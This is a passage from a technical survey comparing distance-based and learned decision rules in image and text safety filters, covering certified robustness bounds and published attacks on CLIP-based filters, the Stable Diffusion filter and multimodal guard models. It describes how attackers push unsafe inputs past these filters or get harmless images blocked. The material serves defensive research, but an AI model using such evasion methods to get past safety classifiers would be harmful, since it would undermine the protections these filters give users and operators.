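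A difference of 0.2 points is also too small to rely on. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 49 percent has a standard error of about half a point, and the comparison doesn't include the variation across repeated training runs. On CIFAR-100, Adv-DPNP scored 25.4 percent under AutoAttack, slightly behind two other forms of adversarial training at 25.6 and 25.7 percent. Its advantage in clean accuracy is more convincing: 3.3 points over TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points on CIFAR-100.

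The attacks were much stronger than in the first evaluation of the fixed-centre loss, and included AutoAttack, which combines white-box and black-box methods. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also increased a standard gradient attack from 20 to 500 steps, which lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 53.3 to 52.5 percent. The attack always succeeded once they allowed large enough changes to the image. An adaptive version that followed the method's own combined loss changed accuracy by 0.3 points. They didn't try minimising the distance to each wrong prototype, or matching the features of an ordinary image from another class. The first omission is less likely to matter here, because the dot products and the distances rank the classes in the same order.

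It is unknown how much the prototypes themselves contribute, because Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues reported no results for Adv-DPNP with a component removed. The full method gained 1.0 point of robust accuracy over plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but the term borrowed from TRADES could account for all of it, since TRADES alone gained 0.8. Isolating the prototypes' effect would require training the same network with the same attacked images and the TRADES term, but with a free softmax head and without the terms that pull features towards their prototypes and push prototypes apart.

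## What can be proved about the robustness of distance-based rules?

The robust accuracies reported so far were measured by running attacks, and a better attack can lower them, as when the fixed-centre network of Pang and colleagues fell from 24.8 percent to under 0.5 percent. A certificate is a proof that the classifier's verdict on an input will stay the same under any change smaller than a certain size, called the certified radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose certified radius covers the attack limit. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy, which no attack can lower, and the accuracy measured under the best attack so far.

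Certificates for distance rules are unusually simple. Researchers have mostly tested them on general image classifiers, and the results on safety filters concern text.

### Half the gap between two distances

Suppose a classifier stores one or more reference points, or prototypes, for each class and picks the class of the nearest one. Let a be the distance from an input to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and b the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If an attacker moves the input by r, the triangle inequality limits the first distance to at most a + r and the second to at least b − r. The verdict can't change while a + r is smaller than b − r, which means while

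$$r < \frac{b-a}{2}$$

In the earlier example, the unsafe input at (3, 1) is 1.41 from the unsafe centre and 3.16 from the safe one. Half the difference between these distances is 0.87, slightly less than the exact margin of 0.89.

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, proved this bound for a broad family of distances. Once the classifier has found the two nearest prototypes, the certificate takes almost no extra computation. The family includes the Mahalanobis distance, for which the certified radius is in Mahalanobis units. If the features have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, a movement of 0.01 in that direction is one unit, so a certified radius of 1 guarantees very little in ordinary distance.

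Saralajew and colleagues also found that how a distance classifier is trained can matter more than its use of distance. They trained two classifiers on MNIST digits, each with 128 prototypes per digit. The first used a loss that widens the gap between the two distances, and the second used a softmax loss. Without an attack, the softmax classifier was more accurate, at 98.3 percent compared with 96.3 percent. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, the softmax classifier's accuracy fell to zero, while the other classifier had a certified accuracy of 79.4 percent.

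The half-gap can also be used to detect attacks when an input's true class is unknown. If an image's half-gap exceeds the attack limit, every image within that limit of it gets the same verdict, including any original that an attacker might have altered to make it. Rejecting every image whose half-gap does not exceed the limit therefore catches all successful attacks within the limit. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, Saralajew and colleagues found that this would also reject about 20 percent of unaltered digits. A safety filter would need the check only for inputs it is about to allow, so in practice the check is a way of choosing a stricter threshold.

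### Tighter proofs for the same classifier

The half-gap can badly understate a classifier's robustness. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, used the fact that the Euclidean boundary between two prototypes is flat. If the prototypes are D apart, the exact distance to the boundary is

$$\frac{b^2-a^2}{2D} = \frac{b-a}{2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{D}$$

The sum a + b equals D only if the input lies on the segment between the prototypes, and is larger everywhere else. Suppose the correct prototype is 1 away from the input and the wrong one is 2 away in the same direction. Half the gap is 0.5, but the boundary is 1.5 away. (Voráček and Hein use this example but print 1 for the half-gap, which doesn't match their formula.)

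When each class has several prototypes, an attacker has to move the input closer to one prototype of a wrong class than to any prototype of the correct class. Voráček and Hein calculate the smallest change that does this by solving a series of small optimisation problems. They also require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some attacks. For their MNIST classifier, the average certified radius was 0.39 using the half-gap, 1.86 using the flat-boundary formula and 1.99 using the exact calculation.

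The table gives results on MNIST for changes of up to 1.58 in Euclidean distance. A change of 1.58 is enough to turn two and a half pixels from black to white, or to shift all 784 pixels by 0.056 each.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Upper limit on robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prototypes from 2020, half-gap proof | 95.8% | 34.4% | 67.1% |
| The same prototypes, exact calculation | 95.8% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
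| Prototypes from 2022, exact calculation | 97.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Every training image as a prototype, exact calculation | 96.9% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Best neural network with a non-random proof | 97.0% | 62.8% | 81.9% |

The first two rows describe the same classifier, so its certified accuracy almost doubled without any change in its robustness. The best prototypes have a higher certified accuracy than the neural network, but the network's true robust accuracy is between 62.8 and 81.9 percent and could be higher than theirs.

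Randomised smoothing, another way to certify a neural network, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common result. Its certificates hold only with high probability. At a radius of 1.5, one smoothed network reached 81.8 percent certified accuracy, compared with 75.5 percent for the 2022 prototypes. At a radius of 2, its certified accuracy was zero, compared with 56.1 percent for the prototypes.

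These MNIST classifiers all compare prototypes with an image's raw pixels, which works poorly for photographs. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, the best pixel-based prototypes from 2020 had 20.4 percent certified accuracy and only 40.7 percent accuracy without an attack. A neural network trained for certification had 32.0 percent certified accuracy and 49.5 percent without an attack.

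### Using every training example

The robustness of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares an input with every stored training example, depends on whether the classes overlap. In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) studied the robustness of such classifiers as the number of training examples grows without limit. They assumed that there are two classes and that the classifier takes a vote among the k nearest examples.

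If k stays fixed as the number of examples grows, the certified radius shrinks to zero wherever both labels can occur. With enough examples, any small neighbourhood contains one point whose k nearest examples are all safe and another whose k nearest are all unsafe, so an attacker can change the label by moving the input only slightly. Accuracy can still be high. If the best possible classifier errs on 10 percent of inputs, a single-neighbour rule approaches 82 percent accuracy.

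A larger k averages out such accidents. Wang and colleagues proved that the vote becomes as robust as the best possible classifier if k grows in proportion to √(dn log n), for n examples with d features. With 10,000 examples and 500 features, that is about 6,800 neighbours, multiplied by a constant. Since this is impractical, they proposed deleting training examples until those with opposite labels are at least a set distance apart, then classifying by the single nearest neighbour. Under attack, this method beat ordinary nearest neighbours on a synthetic dataset and on one for predicting the age of abalone, but gave mixed results on MNIST.

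Overlap between the safe and unsafe classes is a realistic concern for safety filters because people often disagree about whether borderline content is unsafe. A single mislabelled example can move a nearest-neighbour boundary but hardly moves a class mean calculated from thousands of examples.

In *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, Hagai and Weiss (2024) instead assume that every example of one class is at least a distance s from every example of the other. A single-neighbour rule is then perfectly robust on its training images for changes smaller than s/2. This is the half-gap bound with a = 0, since each training image is its own nearest neighbour. For new images, they prove perfect robustness only as the number of training examples goes to infinity.

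They compared this rule, applied to raw pixels, with TRADES on 135 tasks. Each task was to distinguish two classes from CIFAR-10, MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The table gives averages over the 45 CIFAR-10 pairs, with TRADES tuned separately for each pair.

| Images and attack limit | One nearest neighbour | TRADES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test images, no attack | 75.1% | 92.7% |
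| Training images, 8/255 per value | 100% | 74.6% |
| Test images, 8/255 per value | 58.8% | 73.4% |
| Training images, Euclidean change of 1.74 | 100% | 29.3% |
| Test images, Euclidean change of 1.74 | 53.0% | 27.9% |

On test images, TRADES is more robust than nearest neighbours against the attack it was trained for and less robust against the other. The limit on the second attack allows every change that the first limit does and many more, such as changing three values by their full range, although Hagai and Weiss call it only slightly different. Their claim that nearest neighbours are more robust on average depends on giving the two limits equal weight.

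Their MNIST results also look wrong. The limits are 0.3 per pixel and a Euclidean change of 8.4, and the second again allows every change that the first does. Accuracy under the second limit therefore can't be higher, yet they report 85.4 percent for it and 79.4 percent for the first. In Voráček and Hein's exact calculation, a single-neighbour rule had 23.7 percent accuracy at a Euclidean limit of just 2. That was for all ten digits, which is harder than telling two apart, but the difference is still hard to explain.

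Hagai and Weiss don't recommend nearest neighbours on raw pixels for practical use, and suggest trying them in other feature spaces.

### From features back to pixels

A certificate in feature space may guarantee almost no robustness to pixel changes. Voráček and Hein also trained prototypes on the features of AlexNet, an image network that they left unchanged. They measured the size of an attack by how far it moved these features, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had 80.3 percent accuracy without an attack and 40.5 percent certified accuracy at the feature limit they used. When they attacked the pixels instead, accuracy fell to 49 percent with changes of 1/255, 2 percent with changes of 4/255, and zero with changes of 8/255. Both results can hold because a tiny change in the pixels can move the features well beyond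 the certified radius.

Dividing the feature margin by the encoder's Lipschitz constant L, its largest stretching factor, turns a feature certificate into a pixel certificate.

Suppose the encoder takes a 224 by 224 colour image and produces the features in the earlier example. Changing all 150,528 values by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 12.2. To certify a feature margin of 0.89 against such a change, L must be below 0.073, so the encoder must shrink every change to less than a thirteenth of its size. An encoder with L = 10 gives a certified radius of 0.089, which is too small to cover changing 1,000 of the values by one step out of 255.

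Dividing the softmax rule's margin by L gives the same kind of guarantee, so the guarantee depends on the margin and not on whether the rule measures distance. In the earlier example, the learned head has the larger margin for some unsafe inputs and the nearest-centre rule has the larger margin for others.

It is hard to prove that L is small. Multiplying the largest stretching factors of the layers gives a valid upper limit, but usually a very loose one. For ten layers that each at most double a change, the limit is 1,024, even if the network never stretches any change that much. The training penalty that Khan and colleagues used can reduce L, but does not by itself guarantee a limit for every input.

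*Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) instead averages the features of many noisy copies of an image and compares the average with the class prototypes. If the original features have length one and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged encoder has an L of at most 0.8/σ. With σ = 0.5, or half the pixel range, a feature margin of 0.5 gives a certified radius of 0.31, about a fortieth of the 12.2 needed to cover 8/255 on the larger image. The certificate holds only with high probability, because the average is estimated from a finite number of copies.

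### Protecting only the unsafe verdict

A safety filter mainly needs certificates for the inputs it blocks, since most attackers want unsafe content to pass. Pfrommer uses this to certify rules with curved boundaries, provided the unsafe score is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the features. A plane tangent to such a function never rises above it, so the score stays positive at least until the plane reaches zero. The certified radius is therefore the score divided by the product of L and the plane's steepness.

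The strict rule from the earlier example, which allows only inputs within 1.5 of the safe centre, fits this description. Its unsafe score is the distance to the safe centre minus 1.5, which is convex and has a steepness of 1. For the input at (3, 1), the certified radius is 1.66/L. The method gives no certificate for safe inputs, because the score may rise faster than the plane. It also requires the safe region in feature space to be one piece without dents, which may be a poor fit for some kinds of safe content.

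Pfrommer's certificates take milliseconds to compute, while rival methods typically take seconds even for small networks. The method may sacrifice accuracy for this speed. Without a separate feature map, the network correctly classified only 73.4 percent of its training images of cats and dogs, although there is a convex function that classifies them all correctly.

### Safety holes in guard models

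In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied formal verification to text safety filters. They trained three guard models, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sigmoid head. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each encoder and drew a box around the resulting features, rotating the box to fit them closely. A model passes if its head blocks every point in the box.

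The head is linear apart from the sigmoid, so checking one corner of the box is enough. The lowest score comes from the smallest value in the box for each feature with a positive weight, and from the largest value for each feature with a negative weight. In the earlier example, the learned head blocks when the first feature exceeds 2. If the first feature of the known unsafe inputs ranges from 2.5 to 5, the head passes the check. Adding a single unsafe input at 1.5 extends the box and makes the head fail. The same check works for a nearest-centre rule with two centres, because its boundary is also linear.

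All three models failed, both with a single box and with several smaller ones. Kezins and colleagues call the points below the threshold "safety holes". Some of the 10,000 texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold used. Any box containing one of these texts must fail, so for the single box, an ordinary test on the same texts would have given the same result.

Boxes also include many combinations of features that perhaps no text can produce. Suppose 768 features vary independently, have equal weights, and each range over three standard deviations on either side of their mean. The score at the worst corner is then 83 standard deviations from the average score, where real texts would almost never fall. A box can also miss harmful texts. The single box for the Llama model contained only 23 percent of new toxic texts.

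Kezins and colleagues therefore also fitted normal distributions to the toxic features and calculated how much of their probability lay above the threshold. They did this for two thresholds, one that balances the two kinds of error and one low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a separate test set. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the accuracy and recall they report on 100 toxic and 100 harmless texts.

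| Model | Probability above balanced threshold | False-positive rate | Probability above low threshold | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 55% | 6% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 3% | 80% | 3% |

BERT's perfect score comes from a threshold that blocks more than half of harmless texts. The probabilities also describe the fitted distributions, while an attacker would look for the unlikely texts below the threshold. Nor do the probabilities closely match ordinary detection. At the balanced threshold, BERT caught 86 percent of the toxic test texts and Llama caught all of them.

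Even a model that passed the box test could miss harmful text. The proof covers only the head, so an attacker could reword a prompt until the encoder places it outside the box. Kinds of harm absent from the 10,000 texts may lie outside the box without any rewording. Kezins and colleagues also can't convert a safety hole back into words, so they can't tell whether any prompt would produce it.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) gives a guarantee about actual text, against attackers who add a limited number of tokens to a harmful prompt. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the prompt, runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end, one of the versions must be the harmful prompt without them, so the method catches every prompt that the filter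 would have caught without the attack. The certified detection rate was 92 percent on 520 harmful prompts with a filter based on Llama 2, and 100 percent on 120 prompts with one based on DistilBERT, a small language model.

The guarantee holds for any decision rule inside the filter. But checking 21 versions gives a harmless prompt 21 chances to be blocked. If each check had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the combined rate would be 19 percent, though the real rate should be lower because the versions overlap so much. The method is much slower when attackers scatter the extra tokens through the prompt, since there are 161,700 ways to delete three tokens from a prompt of 100. The guarantee does not cover attackers who rewrite the request in different words.

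## How do the rules compare in image safety filters?

Researchers have attacked image safety filters of both kinds, so this comparison doesn't have to rely on tests of ordinary image classifiers. In the most informative experiment, Croce and colleagues tested their stored-example detector of pornographic images alongside LAION's learned head. The encoder had a very large effect, but the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the decision rule.

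### Stored images and a learned head

The stored-example detector assigns each image the label of the most similar image in its pool, so it needs no training. LAION's head has only two classes, "safe" and "unsafe", so Croce and colleagues left the suggestive images out of the pool for this comparison, leaving 1,000 images. The LAION head is a four-layer network, so its decision boundary can be curved. Neither detector is therefore the plain version of its rule, which would have one centre or one weight vector per class.

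Both detectors faced the grey-box attack described earlier. The attacker has only the encoder and pushes an unsafe image's features towards those of 16 safe images, none of which was in the pool. The attack took 200 steps, with pixel changes of up to 8/255. To get safe images blocked, the attacker pushes their features towards those of unsafe images.

| Detector | Unsafe images caught, before attack | Unsafe images caught, after attack | Safe images allowed, before attack | Safe images allowed, after attack |
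| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION's learned head | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
| Nearest stored image, ordinary CLIP | 99.4% | 4.2% | 95.4% | 0.0% |
| Nearest stored image, adversarially trained CLIP | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First and third detectors combined | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

With ordinary encoders, the learned head caught more of the attacked images than the distance rule. But when Croce and colleagues gave the attacker access to the head as well, the head's accuracy fell to zero on both classes. The 28.2 percent therefore measures how much the attacker loses by not knowing the head.

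The grey-box attack is also better suited to attacking the distance rule. It increases an image's similarity to safe images, which is close to what the stored-example detector measures. A learned head may rely on features that hardly affect overall similarity, and an attacker who can't see the head has no reason to target them.

### What the encoder contributed

The second and third rows of the table use the same rule, pool and network architecture, and differ only in how the encoder was trained. This makes them a very clean test of the encoder. The change in training raised the share of attacked unsafe images caught from 4.2 to 82.8 percent.

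The training method is called FARE. It starts from an ordinary CLIP encoder, φ_orig, and trains a copy, φ, to keep the features of attacked images close to the original features of the clean ones. For each training image x, it looks for the pixel change δ that makes this distance largest,

$$\max_{|\delta|_\infty \le 4/255} |\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)|^2$$

and then adjusts the copy to reduce it. This directly limits how far an attacker can move the features, whatever rule reads them afterwards. The method needs no labels. Croce and colleagues trained on ImageNet, so the encoder didn't need a collection of unsafe images to become more robust, and the limit in training was half the limit in the test.

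They also tried the stored-example rule with other encoders, this time with the suggestive images in the pool. The table shows some of the results. Unsafe images that were neither caught nor labelled safe were closest to a suggestive image.

| Encoder | Unsafe caught, before attack | Unsafe caught, after attack | Unsafe labelled safe, after attack | Safe labelled safe, before attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
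| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.0% | 89.4% |
| DreamSim (three encoders, tuned to human judgements of similarity) | 95.6% | 5.4% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| LipSim (Lipschitz constant of 1) | 61.6% | 25.8% | 61.6% | 66.4% |
| CLIP trained with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 18.6% | 88.6% |
| CLIP adversarially trained with ImageNet labels | 79.0% | 70.4% | 8.2% | 74.2% |

DreamSim was the best encoder on clean unsafe images and one of the worst after the attack, so features that match human judgement well can still be easy for an attacker to change. LipSim is built so that its features never move further than the image does. This gives little protection here because the 8/255 limit lets an attacker move the image a Euclidean distance of up to 12.2, while two feature vectors of length one are at most 2 apart.

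The last two rows show how much the results depend on the suggestive class. If human reviewers check every image in that class, the encoder trained with labels lets through 8.2 percent of attacked images, compared with 18.6 percent for FARE, but it recognises only 74.2 percent of ordinary safe images as safe.

### Why this is not a test of the rule

The LAION head and the stored-example detector differ in their false-positive rates as well as their encoders and training data. The head blocked 1.8 percent of clean safe images, compared with 7.8 percent for the robust detector. A stricter threshold on the head would probably have caught more of the attacked images.

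Even without an attack, the robust detector wrongly blocks 7.8 percent of safe images but misses only 1.6 percent of unsafe ones. This bias towards "unsafe" may be one reason it withstands 82.8 percent of attacks on unsafe images but only 56.4 percent of attacks on safe ones.

Croce and colleagues could have run a much better test. Elsewhere in the same study, they used a FARE-trained version of ViT-L/14, the type of CLIP model that supplies the features for LAION's head. Because FARE keeps the features close to the original ones, LAION's head could probably have worked on that encoder without retraining. They report no result for this combination, but if it had caught about 83 percent of attacked images, the choice of rule would hardly matter.

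### An attack aimed at the average

The 82.8 percent is also an upper limit on the detector's robust accuracy, because the attack was not designed for a rule that looks for the single most similar image. For an image with features z and 16 target images with features y₁ to y₁₆, whose average is ȳ,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{16}|z-y_i|^2 = 16\,|z-\bar y|^2 + \text{constant}$$

The attack minimises the total squared distance to 16 safe images, which is the same as minimising the distance to their average. This makes it nearly ideal against a filter that stores one safe centre. If the filter stores individual safe examples instead, the attack can move an image towards an average that isn't close to any of them.

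Suppose the pool contains safe images at (3, 4) and (−3, −4) and an unsafe one at (4, 0), and the attacker starts with an unsafe image at (3, 1). Moving it to the average of the safe images, (0, 0), leaves it 5 from each of them but only 4 from the unsafe one, so the detector still blocks it. An attacker who knew the pool would target the safe image at (3, 4) and need to move the starting image only 0.85 to change the verdict.

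One result suggests that the attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. With a different architecture (ViT-B/16) trained with ImageNet labels, the detector caught 32.2 percent of unsafe images before the attack and 36.8 percent after it. If both figures come from the same images, the attack made the detector catch more of them. However, that encoder was poorly suited to this task, and the FARE encoders show nothing so unusual.

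Croce and colleagues ran sensible checks on the FARE encoder. Raising the number of attack steps to 1,000 barely changed its robust accuracy, and a black-box attack with 5,000 queries found no further failures. However, these checks used a different task, judging which of two images looks more like a third, and allowed pixel changes only half as large. The researchers did not run them on the pornography detector, and report no attack by someone who has the stored images.

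Results also vary somewhat between runs. In the test with suggestive images in the pool, the robust detector caught 75.0 percent of attacked unsafe images and put 6.4 percent in the suggestive class. Removing the suggestive images from the pool can only reassign that 6.4 percent, so the detector should catch at most 81.4 percent without them. The reported figure is 82.8 percent, so the attack or the images must have differed slightly between the tests.

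I think the 82.8 percent figure is good evidence that an adversarially trained encoder helps a great deal, but weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

### Blocking when either detector objects

The combined detector in the first table blocks an image if either LAION's head or the robust stored-example detector classifies it as unsafe. Croce and colleagues attacked the two separately and counted an unsafe image as caught if at least one detector withstood the attack on it. This count is cautious because a real attacker would need one altered image that fools both.

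The robust detector and LAION's head together caught 91.0 percent of attacked unsafe images, 8.2 points more than the robust detector alone. LAION's head caught only 28.2 percent of attacked images overall, but it caught nearly half of those that got past the robust detector.

Those 8.2 points depend on the attacker not knowing the head. A white-box attack reduces the head to zero, so the same calculation would give 82.8 percent, and a better attack on the stored-example detector could lower that further.

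The combination blocks 10.4 percent of safe images without any attack, compared with 1.8 percent for LAION's head alone. Croce and colleagues consider this acceptable for cleaning a training dataset, which seems right when there are billions of images to spare, but a forum would reject about one safe upload in ten. The combination also makes it easier for an attacker to get safe images blocked, because fooling either detector is enough. Only 9.3 percent of safe images still passed after such an attack.

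### The Stable Diffusion filter

Stable Diffusion's safety filter is a similarity rule that many people have actually used. Its developers did not document it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the method from the code of version 1.4. The filter has 17 stored vectors, c₁ to c₁₇, each with its own threshold t, and blocks an image with CLIP features z if

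$$\max_i\,[\cos(z,c_i)-t_i] > 0$$

The stored vectors are CLIP's features for words and phrases, not averages of unsafe images. The filter can compare them with a picture because CLIP's training places a picture near its description. This made the filter easy to build, as its designers needed no labelled images to produce the vectors.

Three further vectors represent "special care" concepts. When an image is close to one of them, the filter lowers the thresholds for the other 17 concepts. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.19 to a concept whose threshold is 0.20 would normally pass, but it would fail if the filter had lowered the threshold to 0.18. Some descriptions of the filter list 17 concepts and others list 20, depending on whether they include these three.

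The filter has no safe centre, so it is the permissive kind described earlier. Rando and colleagues found that all 17 concepts are sexual, so images of violence and gore pass without any attack. The special care concepts all refer to children, but they only make the filter stricter about sexual content, so violent images of children pass too.

Having no safe reference can also cause false alarms. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden's, Penelope Cruz's, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump unusually close to one of the stored concepts. A rule that also measured similarity to ordinary photographs might have let these images through because they resembled ordinary photographs even more, though nobody tested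 this.

The developers published the vectors but not the words they encode, because they said they wanted to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 words exactly. A white-box attacker hardly needs the words, because anyone who runs the model has the encoder, the vectors and the thresholds.

### Are similarity thresholds fragile?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, argue that this type of rule is inherently fragile. The filter compares an input with one harmful concept at a time and blocks it if the similarity exceeds a threshold. An attacker therefore only has to make the input slightly less similar to the concept, and can keep most of the harmful meaning. The attacker can also tell which side of the threshold each attempt is on by seeing whether the filter allows or blocks it.

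This argument is about filters that check text prompts before an image exists. The part about similarity also applies to image features. The part about feedback applies to any filter that gives a yes-or-no answer, including one with a softmax head, so it is not a reason to prefer either rule.

Zhang and colleagues propose comparing each prompt with sets of both harmful and benign examples, using a small network trained to separate the two. This in effect gives the filter a safe reference, which Stable Diffusion's filter lacks. They also edit the harmful part of the generated image instead of refusing to show it, so the attacker learns less from each attempt. Hiding the verdict should slow down an attacker who can only submit prompts, but it doesn't hinder one who has the whole system and can compute the verdict directly.

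### Near zero for every rule on CLIP features

Qu and colleagues attacked seven open image safety filters in 2024, including the Stable Diffusion filter and LAION's detector. The table gives robust accuracy on safe and unsafe images combined after their 100-step gradient attack. The attack had a much tighter limit than the one Croce and colleagues used.

| Filter | How it decides | Real-world images | AI-generated images |
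| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion filter | Similarity to stored concepts, with thresholds | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Q16 | Similarity to two learned reference vectors | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| LAION's detector | Learned head | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MultiHeaded | Five learned linear heads | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| NudeNet | Whole network trained for the task | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| InstructBLIP | Written answer from a general vision-language model | 47.2% | 56.5% |
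| LLaVA | Written answer from a general vision-language model | 71.2% | 58.7% |

The first four filters all use CLIP features. Two decide by similarity and two by a learned head, and the attack beat all four on nearly every image. Any difference in margin between the rules was evidently tiny compared with how far the attack could move ordinary CLIP features.

The three filters are equally defenceless against the most effective attack, which is the one an attacker will use. Qu and colleagues' averages suggested instead that filters built on CLIP were more robust than NudeNet. On real-world images, LAION's detector averaged 50.7 percent, the Stable Diffusion filter 41.3 percent and NudeNet 29.9 percent. But these averages combine three real attacks with random noise, which hardly affected any filter, so a filter that failed completely against all three attacks would still average about 25 percent.

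The rules perform differently under weaker attacks. After DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that works, the Stable Diffusion filter still classified 4.7 percent of real-world images correctly, and LAION's detector 42.3 percent. This gap disappears under the stronger attack, so it probably reflects how well DeepFool suits each rule. A tester who used only DeepFool might conclude that learned heads are far safer.

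The two vision-language models look much better, but I doubt the attacks on them were strong enough. DeepFool reduced accuracy on real-world images to 45.8 percent for LLaVA and 16.3 percent for InstructBLIP, well below the figures in the table, so the 100-step attack was not the strongest available. That attack could also affect the label only through the model's written answer, which a separate language model then sorted into "safe" or "unsafe".

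The same caution applies to PerspectiveVision, the filter that Qu and colleagues made by fine-tuning LLaVA on their own labelled images. It kept 92.6 percent accuracy under the 100-step attack, although its training didn't include attacked images. Such a large gain without adversarial training should be confirmed with a stronger attack.

### One encoder and one training set

While building PerspectiveVision, Qu and colleagues came close to making the comparison that is missing elsewhere. They trained two simpler filters on the same CLIP features and labelled images. One used small learned heads, and the other compared an image with two optimised reference vectors, as Q16 does. Each filter had a separate copy for each of the 11 categories of unsafe content.

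On test images from their own dataset, the learned heads had an F1 score of 0.859 and the reference vectors 0.687. On five datasets from elsewhere, the order reversed, with averages of 0.70 for the heads and 0.80 for the reference vectors. (Qu and colleagues print 0.752 for the heads, which doesn't match their five separate scores.)

This is only weak evidence that similarity copes better with unfamiliar images, because three of the five datasets seem to contain only unsafe images, and a filter can score higher on those simply by blocking more. Of the two datasets with both safe and unsafe images, each filter did better on one. Without false-positive rates, we can't tell whether the reference vectors generalised better or were just stricter. The robustness tests covered only the final LLaVA-based filter, so the one pair of rules that shared an encoder and training data was not tested under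 attack.

### Making a guard block safe images

Most of these tests concern unsafe images that pass the filter. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite attack, which makes a filter block harmless images. In its scenario, someone posts slightly altered pictures of pets or landscapes online. When other people download them and use them in requests to a chatbot or an image editor, the service's guard model blocks the requests. A competitor might do this to make a service look unreliable, and the service's operator might respond by switching the guard off.

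The tests covered four guard models that read an image and a prompt together: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. All four write their verdict as text, so their decision rule is a softmax. The attacker has the guard's weights but can't know what prompt a user will add to the image.

The attack both raises the probability that the guard answers "unsafe" to a handful of sample prompts and moves the image's features towards those of a varied set of unsafe images. When moving the features, it gives the most weight to the unsafe images that are already closest, which suits a nearest-example rule better than aiming at an average would. Nobody has reported this kind of attack against the detector built by Croce and colleagues.

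With pixel changes of up to 8/255, 70 to 81 percent of attempts succeeded on realistic prompts that the attack had not seen, depending on the guard and the set of pictures. At 16/255, 76 to 86 percent succeeded. Before the attack, the guards blocked almost none of the same pictures. The tests used only 100 pictures from each of two collections, but the effect is far too large for that to matter.

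Matching features seems to make the attack work on unfamiliar prompts. An older method that only raised the probability of "unsafe" succeeded against Llama Guard 96.5 percent of the time on the prompts used to develop it, but 68.7 percent on new ones. For the combined attack, the rates were 98.9 and 82.8 percent. The combined attack also succeeded 75 to 78 percent of the time when the guard received the image without a prompt.

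The attack also succeeds more often when the attacker collects more unsafe images. Shi and colleagues report 38 percent success with one reference image, 82 percent with 50 and 85 percent with 100. The 38 percent figure is puzzling because an older attack that matched a single unsafe image succeeded 59.2 percent of the time against the same guard.

These results don't include a comparison of decision rules. But feature matching also works against distance rules, so replacing the guard's softmax with a distance rule would probably not be enough to stop it.

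Keeping the weights secret seems to help. Images made to fool one guard fooled the others only 0.7 to 3.7 percent of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the guards' different vision encoders. But they didn't try to make the attack transfer, because the attacker they imagined was a competitor that would not want to disrupt its own guard. An attacker without that concern might fool other guards more often.

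Simple processing of the image before it reached the guard helped less. Against Llama Guard at 8/255, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 78.4 to 71.2 percent, and average smoothing, the most effective option, reduced it to 61.4 percent. The attack was not adapted to this processing, and an adaptive attacker would probably regain some of the lost success.

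## How do the rules compare in text safety filters?

Researchers have compared the two rules more directly for text than for images. Two studies fitted a distance rule and a learned head to the same language model, using the same labelled prompts. Neither tested the rules against an attacker who knows the filter. Such tests exist for other text filters, but they mostly compare guard models.

### From the last token to a verdict

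Chrabąszcz and colleagues call their distance-based filter the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM). It works inside the language model that will answer the prompt. Each of that model's layers, 32 in the Llama model they used, produces a vector for every token. MLPM uses only the vector of the last token, which can carry information from the whole prompt. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens instead lowered the F1 score by about two to three points.

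At each layer, the filter measures the Mahalanobis distance from the last token's vector to the centres of the safe and harmful prompts, and turns the two distances into a probability of harm. It then multiplies each layer's probability by a learned weight, adds up the results and applies a sigmoid.

If d_h and d_s are the distances to the harmful and safe centres, and w_l is the weight of layer l, the layer's probability of harm and the filter's score are

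$$P_l = \frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h}+e^{-d_s}}, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma\Big(\sum_l w_l P_l\Big)$$

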